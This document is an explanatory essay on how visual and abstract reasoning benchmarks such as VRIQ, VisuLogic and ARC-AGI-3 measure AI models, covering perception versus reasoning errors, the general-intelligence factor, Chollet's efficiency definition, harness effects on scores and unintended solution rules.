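Training results on *VisuRiddles* suggest that models need both perception and reasoning. The full training raised a small model's score from 24.6% to 46.8%. Training on descriptions alone raised it only to 33.3%, reinforcement learning alone to 29.4%, and worked solutions alone to 39.5%.

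### Sorting the errors by hand

A description is less likely to contain hints if its writer sees only one picture at a time. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a model describe each picture in a puzzle separately, then gave the solver both the pictures and the descriptions. They used Mini-ARC, ACRE and Bongard-LOGO, three puzzle sets in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples.

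The same model did significantly better with this extra step. A weaker model given a stronger model's descriptions scored nearly as high as the stronger model did alone. This suggests that most of the stronger model's lead came from seeing better.

The researchers also read the models' reasoning and assigned each failure to one of four steps:

1. seeing the examples
2. finding the rule
3. seeing the test picture
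4. applying the rule

About 80% of the failures were errors of perception, in the first or third step. Wang and colleagues classified each failure by its earliest error, so a failure that began with a misread example counts only as a failure to see, even if the model would have missed the rule anyway. The 80% is therefore an upper limit on the share of failures that better perception could fix. If 80 out of 100 failures begin with a misread picture, and in half of those the model would have missed the rule even with perfect perception, then better perception would fix only 40 of the 100.

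### Describing a puzzle before solving it

In *VRIQ*, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues checked whether each model's own description of a puzzle was right. They used DiagVRIQ, a diagnostic set containing 209 of their natural-image puzzles: 98 matrices, 60 sequences and 51 odd-one-out puzzles. They chose puzzles that they could describe completely in words without revealing the rule or the answer. GPT-5.2 drafted a reference description for each puzzle, and an annotator checked that it covered every panel and option without stating the rule or favouring any answer.

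The model describes the puzzle as if to someone who can't see it, then reasons and gives its answer, all in one response. GPT-5.2 compares the description with the reference and marks it right or wrong. The model's accuracy then splits into two parts:

accuracy = P(D) × P(A | D) + P(not D) × P(A | not D).

P(D) is the share of puzzles that the model describes correctly, and P(not D) is the share it doesn't. P(A | D) is its accuracy on the puzzles it describes correctly, and P(A | not D) is its accuracy on the others. For GPT-5.6 Sol, overall accuracy is 0.847 × 0.881 + 0.153 × 0.875 = 0.880.

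The table gives the results for all five models, in percent. The accuracies after a wrong description follow from the published counts.

| Model | Descriptions right | Accuracy after a right description | Accuracy after a wrong description | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 12.0 | 52.0 | 23.4 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.2 | 69.2 | 22.8 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o | 92.3 | 90.7 | 12.5 | 84.7 |
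| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6 | 91.1 | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.7 | 88.1 | 87.5 | 88.0 |

The three older models did far better when they described the picture correctly. When they described it incorrectly, they did no better than guessing, as one would expect if they had misread it.

The two 2026 models solved the puzzles they described wrongly almost as often as those they described correctly. Sol solved 156 of the 177 puzzles it described correctly and 28 of the 32 it described wrongly. It can't have badly misread many of those 32 puzzles, so most of the "wrong" descriptions must have another cause. Sol may have left out a detail it had seen, or made a mistake that didn't affect the rule.

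The judge also makes errors. It agreed with human annotators on 92.8% of all 1,045 descriptions but disagreed with them on about 17 of Sol's. If all of those were correct descriptions that the judge marked wrong, they would make up about half of the 32.

A model can also see a puzzle poorly even when the judge marks its description right. The judge's instructions allow small omissions and tell it not to consider whether the description contains enough information to solve the puzzle. A model could correctly report a stack of logs in every panel, then miscount the logs while reasoning, and the error would look like a failure to reason.

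With these reservations, the errors seem to change as models improve. LLaVA gave a correct description in only 12 of the 153 puzzles it got wrong, compared with 21 of 25 for Sol and 16 of 19 for Claude Opus 5. Wang and colleagues reported almost the reverse, with 80% of errors attributed to failures of perception, but they used abstract figures, which are probably harder to describe than photographs of familiar things.

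Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues do not treat the description as the model's inner representation of the picture. The model writes the description before its visible reasoning, but a reasoning model may have worked on the puzzle before writing anything, so the description could partly result from the solution.

### Supplying a correct description

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also gave the three older models the verified descriptions along with the pictures. Pooling the published results for the three kinds of puzzle gives these accuracies, in percent:

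| Model | Without the verified description | With it | After the model's own right description |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 26.8 | 48.3 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.7 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4o | 84.7 | 88.0 | 90.7 |

The last two columns show that every model does about as well with a verified description as it does after describing the puzzle correctly itself, which suggests that the describe-then-solve test works reasonably well for these three models. The last column may be slightly higher because the puzzles that a model can describe are also a little easier to solve.

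Correct information about the picture helped LLaVA and Qwen most on sequences, the puzzles they described worst, raising their scores by 41.7 and 28.4 points. Even with that information, LLaVA failed on about half of the 209 puzzles and Qwen on about a third, so trouble seeing the pictures explains only part of their difficulty.

Some of the gain may arise because models reason more easily from text than from a picture, even when they see the picture correctly. The experiment also left out Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose own descriptions are the hardest to interpret. If a verified description didn't raise their scores, that would be good evidence that their remaining errors on these puzzles don't come from misreading the picture.

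### Tools for looking more closely

Another way to help a model see is to let it inspect the picture. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 on all 1,391 puzzles with and without a tool that could crop, zoom and rotate images and run Python code. These are the accuracies, in percent:

| Kind of puzzle | Abstract, without tools | Abstract, with tools | Natural, without tools | Natural, with tools |
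|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solids | 23.8 | 35.2 | 48.6 | 96.4 |
| Rotation | 41.9 | 68.2 | 40.2 | 91.8 |
| Matrices | 35.5 | 46.8 | 62.3 | 75.3 |
| Odd one out | 31.1 | 52.8 | 59.1 | 69.8 |
| Sequences | 36.8 | 48.9 | 69.0 | 80.0 |
| Average | 33.8 | 50.4 | 55.8 | 82.7 |

The gains are large, but they don't show how much of o3's trouble was with seeing, because the tools also let it run code and use more computation. In one puzzle, the solver has to work out how a compass will look after its next turn. With the tools, o3 rotated the picture by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and compared the results with the options. The puzzle is supposed to test mental rotation, so the tools did part of the reasoning as well as helping o3 see.

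In another puzzle, a matrix of black and white circles, o3 failed at both seeing and reasoning. It worked for 352 seconds, cropped the image 13 times and ran a circle-detection program eight times, but still miscounted the circles. It also missed the rule that any circle black in both of the first two columns disappears in the third. The method used by Wang and colleagues would probably count this as a failure to see, because the miscount came first, but o3 might have missed the rule even with the right count.

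Changing the picture's size is a cleaner test because it doesn't give the model any code to run. In *VisRes Bench*, raising the resolution from 512 to 1,024 pixels improved accuracy by 11.3 points on tasks that mainly test perception. It also added 8.4 points on puzzles that combine several rules or attributes, so some apparent reasoning failures were due to small pictures. Resizing had a similar effect on Kimi-K3's *VisuLogic* score.

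In *VRIQ*, the testers shrank each picture to at most 250,000 pixels for the main tests. That is about 500 by 500 for a whole puzzle with its options, slightly less than the lower resolution in *VisRes Bench*. Some of the errors may therefore come from the size of the pictures rather than from the models.

### Puzzles that are hard to describe

The 209 puzzles in DiagVRIQ include none on rotation or solids, because Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues couldn't describe those in words without losing information or giving away the answer. On natural images, tools helped o3 most with these kinds of puzzle, raising its score by about 50 points, so the diagnostic set leaves out the puzzles on which perception may matter most. It also has no abstract figures, so its results may not apply to benchmarks like *MM-IQ* and *VisuLogic*.

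A generator could fill part of this gap. A tester could make matrices with easy and hard rules and give current models the picture, the printed description or both. A model that solved the hard matrices from the description but not from the picture would mainly be failing to see, while one that failed with both would mainly be failing to reason. The description would have to include some irrelevant features, because listing only the relevant ones would hint at the rule.

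For exam puzzles, people could describe each panel without seeing the rest of the puzzle, as the model did for Wang and colleagues, so they wouldn't know the rule and couldn't give it away. But they might leave out the feature the rule depends on, such as the number of crossings, so other people would have to try solving the puzzles from the text before anyone tested a model on it.

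## What a score says about general intelligence

Abstract puzzles come from intelligence tests, and psychologists have good evidence that people who score high on one such test tend to score high on many others. A model that solves the puzzles well can therefore seem intelligent in general, but the evidence from people doesn't establish whether a model's high score also goes with high scores on other tests.

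### Why one test can predict others in people

When psychologists give a large group of people many mental tests, those who do well on one tend to do well on the rest, even if the tests have little in common. For example, people who are good at completing matrices usually know more words than average. Psychologists call this the positive manifold, because every correlation between the tests is positive. (A correlation is 1 if two scores rise together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.)

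In 1904, Charles Spearman explained the positive correlations between mental tests with a general ability, g, that contributes to every test. In the simplest version, each test has a loading, which is its correlation with g, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 would correlate at 0.56. Raven's matrices have a fairly high loading, so scores on them roughly predict how a person will do on many other tests, even though the matrices contain no words.

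Psychologists still disagree about whether g is a single ability or a by-product of many overlapping skills. Either way, a matrix score helps predict scores on other tests, but only for test-takers who resemble the people in the original studies. Someone who has practised on thousands of matrices may get a high score that no longer predicts their vocabulary. This kind of prediction fails completely for a pocket calculator, which is better than anyone at arithmetic but has no vocabulary, even though the two skills correlate in people.

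Abilities could be correlated differently in models than in people, because developers choose what to train models on. Yan and colleagues trained a small model on generated puzzles, and its score rose by about 20 points on one set of exam puzzles but by less than five on another.

### Whether scores rise together across models

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor in the test scores of 591 language models. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the tests had an average correlation of 0.73 and an average loading of 0.81, so the general factor accounts for about 66% (0.81 squared) of the differences in scores. An earlier study found a lower average correlation, 0.56, and three related abilities: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

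Models' scores on different tests also correlate positively (a positive manifold), but this may mostly reflect the models' size. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters scored higher on the general factor. In the earlier study, comprehension had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count. Similarly, in a group of children of mixed ages, those with bigger feet know more words because they are older. A study closer to the human ones would compare models of about the same size and training budget.

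Some of the evidence is also weak. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the correlations between six text benchmarks were all positive, but the one between writing code and answering hard knowledge questions was only 0.04. The paper set a minimum of only five models for each pair of benchmarks. If this pair had only five, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.87 to 0.89.

These studies used text benchmarks, so they don't show whether a model that is good at abstract puzzles is good at other things. A narrower check is possible with ARC Prize's results page, which has 19 entries from July to November 2026 with scores on both ARC-AGI-2 (grid puzzles) and ARC-AGI-3 (games). The rank correlation between the two is 0.89, so models that did well on the puzzles usually did well on the games.

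The forecast can be poor for a single model, though. Nine of the 19 models scored at least 89% on ARC-AGI-2. Six of those scored above 96% on ARC-AGI-3, but Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 35.0%, Claude Opus 5 30.2% and GPT-5.6 7.8%. The page doesn't list the test software used for each score, which matters a lot.

The forecast may be worse still between puzzles that a model receives as text and puzzles that it has to see. Three models have scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and *VisuLogic*, the latter from Zhan and colleagues' test with plain pictures (in percent):

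| Model | *VisuLogic* | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 47.1 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 39.7 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33.0 | 72.9 |

The two benchmarks rank the three models in exactly opposite orders. With only three models, this would happen by chance one time in six, so it is only a hint. But both benchmarks are supposed to test abstract reasoning, and the model someone would choose as the best reasoner using one benchmark comes last on the other.

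### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet objects to the whole approach of inferring intelligence from skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argues that a developer can buy almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without the weights and averages, his formula has this form:

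intelligence = generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience).

Generalization difficulty is high when the test situations are very different from anything the system has prepared for. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on the same difficult tasks. If one needed 10 units of prior knowledge and experience and the other needed 1,000, the first is 100 times as intelligent by this measure.

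Nobody can calculate the exact value for a real model, because the formula measures knowledge in terms of the shortest possible computer programs, and there is no general way to find those. Companies also rarely publish what their models trained on. But the formula shows that a plain accuracy score leaves out what a model already knew and how much it practised. On *VisuRiddles*, a small model trained on 24,000 generated puzzles beat GPT-5 by 18 points, but that doesn't show that it is more intelligent.

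Evidence of past practice sometimes turns up by accident. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that when ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it didn't tell the model which number stood for which colour, but the model's reasoning still correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The model had evidently seen ARC material in training, though it could have learned the colour code without practising on many tasks.

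Some training may only teach a model to read the input. Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2025), in *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?*, tested LLaMA2-7b, a small language model, on puzzles written as text. It scored 12.9% on RAVEN matrices with eight options, about what guessing would give. They then trained only the first layer, which turns words into numbers. The model's score rose to about the level it reached when they adapted all the layers, which gave a perfect score on the RAVEN matrices.

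Yun and colleagues conclude that failing a zero-shot test doesn't prove a system can't reason abstractly. They compare such a system to a database program that can apply logical rules only to data in its own format. Nobody would expect the program to work on another format without conversion.

The point about zero-shot tests is fair, but the experiment is weaker evidence of hidden reasoning than it looks. It used the original RAVEN, in which the correct answer can be found from the options alone, so the model may have learned that shortcut. The experiment also included training the first layer on one RAVEN layout with the correct answers randomly shuffled, which removed the logic. This helped the model learn new layouts almost as much as training with the correct answers did, so most of what carried over was familiarity with the vocabulary. Chollet would also count the thousands of training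 examples against the model.

### VRIQ under both views

On *VRIQ*, the human averages are nearly the same for all five kinds of abstract puzzle, while the models' scores vary enormously. These are the accuracies that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues report, in percent:

| Kind of puzzle | People | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 other models, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
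| Rotation | 93.3 | 84.8 | 76.8 | 55.1 | 25.8 |
| Matrices | 88.3 | 80.1 | 46.1 | 60.3 | 28.9 |
| Sequences | 93.3 | 79.7 | 27.8 | 25.6 | 25.9 |
| Odd one out | 91.7 | 65.1 | 60.4 | 30.2 | 25.5 |
| Solids | 85.0 | 44.8 | 23.8 | 35.2 | 28.1 |
| Average | 90.3 | 70.9 | 47.0 | 41.3 | 26.8 |

Gemini solved 60.3% of the matrices but scored at chance on the sequences, although both require finding a rule in a row of figures. The human scores are averages over many people, so one person's scores may have varied more between tasks than the averages do. Still, a person who got most of the matrices right but had to guess on every sequence would be very unusual.

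Across the 20 models, rotation scores correlate at 0.93 with odd-one-out scores (0.87 without Sol) but at only 0.47 with solids scores (0.09 without Sol). This is roughly the opposite of the human pattern, in which spatial tests usually correlate more strongly with each other than with other kinds of test. However, most of the models scored near chance, so these correlations depend heavily on two or three models.

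A single average is a poor summary of what these models can do. Sol's average of 70.9% combines scores close to people's on rotation and matrices with a score about 40 points below theirs on solids.

The rotation and solids puzzles differ in both source and task, so the high rotation scores can't simply be credited to the Python program that generated the rotation puzzles. The older models' results don't help separate the effects of source and task, because those models were guessing on both sets of puzzles.

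The natural-image puzzles allow a partial check, because people wrote both the rotation and the solids puzzles in that set. If the source caused the whole gap between rotation and solids, the gap should disappear there. It shrank from 53 points to 24 for Opus 5 and grew from 20 to 25 for Gemini. For Sol it reversed, from 40 points in favour of rotation to 20 in favour of solids. The source had no consistent effect in these results.

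Sol had the strangest result, solving 84.8% of the abstract rotation puzzles but only 35.1% of the natural ones, while Gemini and Opus 5 solved 80.4% and 74.2% of the natural ones. Sol's natural score was the same at medium and high reasoning effort, which suggests a systematic problem, perhaps in how it processes those pictures. Its high score on rotating drawn shapes didn't carry over to photographs of objects.

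Chollet would ask how much practice each model had before taking *VRIQ*. Developers can generate rotation puzzles by the million, so rotation is where practice can most easily raise a score. Practice might explain the jump from an average of 25.8% for the older models to 72.2% for the three newer ones, but so might better vision, and no published data would distinguish the two explanations. The test conditions also differed. GPT-5.2, which averaged 35.5%, ran with its reasoning switched off, while Sol ran at high effort with a much longer answer limit than other commercial models. A better model probably accounts for only part of the 35-point difference between them.

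OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since these figures were published, so some of the gaps in the table have probably narrowed.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency

Chollet's foundation tried to build his definition into the scoring of ARC-AGI-3. A player's score for each level depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who are also new to the game:

level score = (human actions / player's actions)².

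The human figure is roughly the median for the people who finished the level. If that figure is 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25% on the level, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first makes up 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. The formula caps the ratio at 1.15 so that one lucky exploit can't make up for failures elsewhere.

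A score of 100% is therefore well above what a typical person scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. People who give up on a game get no credit for its remaining levels, and those who finish slowly lose points because of the squaring.

Counting actions penalizes blind trial and error, which makes it a better measure of learning than accuracy alone. But it covers only learning during the game. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper doesn't count reasoning steps or tool calls as actions, and the score doesn't account for practice before the test. A model that had trained on a million similar games would start with a large advantage and get a higher efficiency score. ARC Prize wants its official leaderboard to discount such gains "to the extent possible",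 but it can't see the companies' training data.

### One model, two scores

A model needs a harness to play the games in ARC-AGI-3. The harness is software that sends the model each screen, stores its notes and passes on its moves. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.5%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and OpenAI investigated why a model that had solved open problems in mathematics did so poorly at simple games.

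OpenAI found two causes in the official harness. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model kept a record of its moves and brief notes but lost the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, which is about 40 screens at most, since each screen has 4,096 cells. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

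When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own features for preserving reasoning and shortening long histories. These are the scores, in percent:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
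|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |

More reasoning helped a lot with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none". A likely explanation is that the model spent much of its effort under the Standard harness repeating work it had already done. The adapter was also cheaper, at about $18,800 for the best run compared with $26,100.

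These results could mean that the Standard harness understated the model's ability. People remember their earlier thoughts as they play the games. A person who forgot every thought after each move and had only a few notes would also play badly, and nobody would treat their score as a measure of their intelligence. OpenAI trains and sells its models with their reasoning preserved, so removing it tests them under conditions that are rare in practice.

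The other reading is that the score measures the model and the harness together. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. A harness can also contain human insight. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a test of a harness that researchers had built around three public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game but left it at 0% on a different one.

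The first reading seems right about Astra. Unlike a harness designed by people who have studied the games, the adapter contains no strategies for them, only general memory features that any developer can use. It also worked on 55 games that the public has never seen. But the second reading is right about comparisons. If harnesses can change a score by 40 points, a table of models is informative only when it gives the harness for each row. ARC Prize now reports results for the two harnesses separately, because they "answer different evaluation questions".

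The same problem affects the comparison between Sol and Opus 5. Sol leads by 24 points on *VRIQ*, and Opus 5 leads by 22 points on ARC-AGI-3. But Sol had a longer answer limit on *VRIQ*, and its ARC-AGI-3 score came from a harness that discarded its reasoning. Either lead could shrink or disappear under equal conditions, so the scores are not clear evidence that the two models have different strengths.

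Astra's near-perfect score at the lowest effort also raises Chollet's question again, because a model that needs so little reasoning to master a new game either learns very quickly or is already familiar with games of this kind. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained Astra on imitations of ARC-AGI-3, but the format had been public for months.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* accurately states that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. By November, GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 had all scored above 97% as well. ARC Prize accepts that Astra beat the human baseline, using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But it does not claim that the model has general intelligence, which by its definition requires learning any skill that a person can learn, as efficiently as a person. The benchmark's 55 games all use the same kind of grid and cover a tiny part of those skills.

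### Right answers from unintended rules

A score can also mislead if the model gets the right answers by rules that the designers didn't intend. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) designed the tasks in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* with this in mind. They give the example of an ARC task that involves counting objects and comparing the totals. A system might solve it without having learned to count or compare, by using some other trick that happens to work on that one grid.

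ConceptARC has 30 tasks for each concept, all easy for people. A system that has grasped the concept "inside and outside" should solve nearly all of its tasks, while a trick that works on half of them would score near 50%. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) reports early results of 91% for people, 52% for the winner of the first ARC competition and 25% for GPT-4.

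By 2025, o3 had slightly overtaken people on accuracy when it received the grids as numbers. (The human score it beat, 73%, comes from the same study as the 91%. The lower number may count only first attempts.)

Beger, Mitchell and colleagues also asked the models to state the rule behind each answer, and sorted the rules by hand into those that matched the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that were wrong. When the input was numbers, the models relied on unintended rules more often than people did. Gemini, for example, sorted objects by the number that stood for their colour. When the input was images, the models' accuracy fell sharply, but they often described the right rule and then failed to produce the right grid.

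Accuracy therefore overstated how similar the models were to people when the models worked from numbers, and understated their ability to find rules when they worked from images. The method is reliable only if the models used the rules they stated. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rules almost always matched the models' answers, which suggests that they did, but a model could still reach an answer one way and explain it another. The human data are less complete than the model data because the original study collected rules only for tasks that people had solved.

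How much an unintended rule matters is debatable. If it fits every example, the solver has no logical reason to reject it. But people reject a rule based on the numeric codes for colours because they expect the colours in a picture to matter, not arbitrary numbers. A model without that expectation may solve many test puzzles and then fail where a person wouldn't.

ARC-AGI-3 is probably less open to this problem. Each game has several levels that reuse and combine the same rules, so a guessed rule that works only by coincidence is likely to fail on a later level and waste actions. ARC Prize reports that Astra wrote down the games' rules in a compact logical shorthand. Researchers could compare those notes with the games' code to check how often Astra had found the real rules.

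### What each source of puzzles can show

Generated puzzles can show how well a model applies a known list of rules, and how its accuracy changes with difficulty or irrelevant detail. They are also the only puzzles that let researchers come close to measuring efficiency in Chollet's sense, because researchers know exactly how many puzzles a small network built from scratch was trained on and which rules were missing from its training. They don't have this information for a commercial model, so its high score on generated puzzles shows skill with the listed rules but can't show that it would find a rule outside the list.

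A model that scores above trained candidates on new civil service exam puzzles could probably pass that part of the exam. But employers use the exam because they think candidates who do well on it will be good at other things, and that inference rests on experience with people. Researchers would have to test it separately for models, for example by checking whether *VisuLogic* scores predict performance on office work among models of similar size. Practice on exam-style puzzles would weaken any such link in models, as it does in people.

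New hidden puzzles come closest to testing whether a model can learn something unfamiliar, but they show adaptation only within one format. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so a high score in one format may not carry over to another, although part of that gap came from the harness. A model's first score on a new format, before its developers have had a chance to prepare for it, is probably the most informative result. The ARC-AGI-3 scores from March 2026 would have been ideal for this purpose if the harness had let the models remember their own reasoning.
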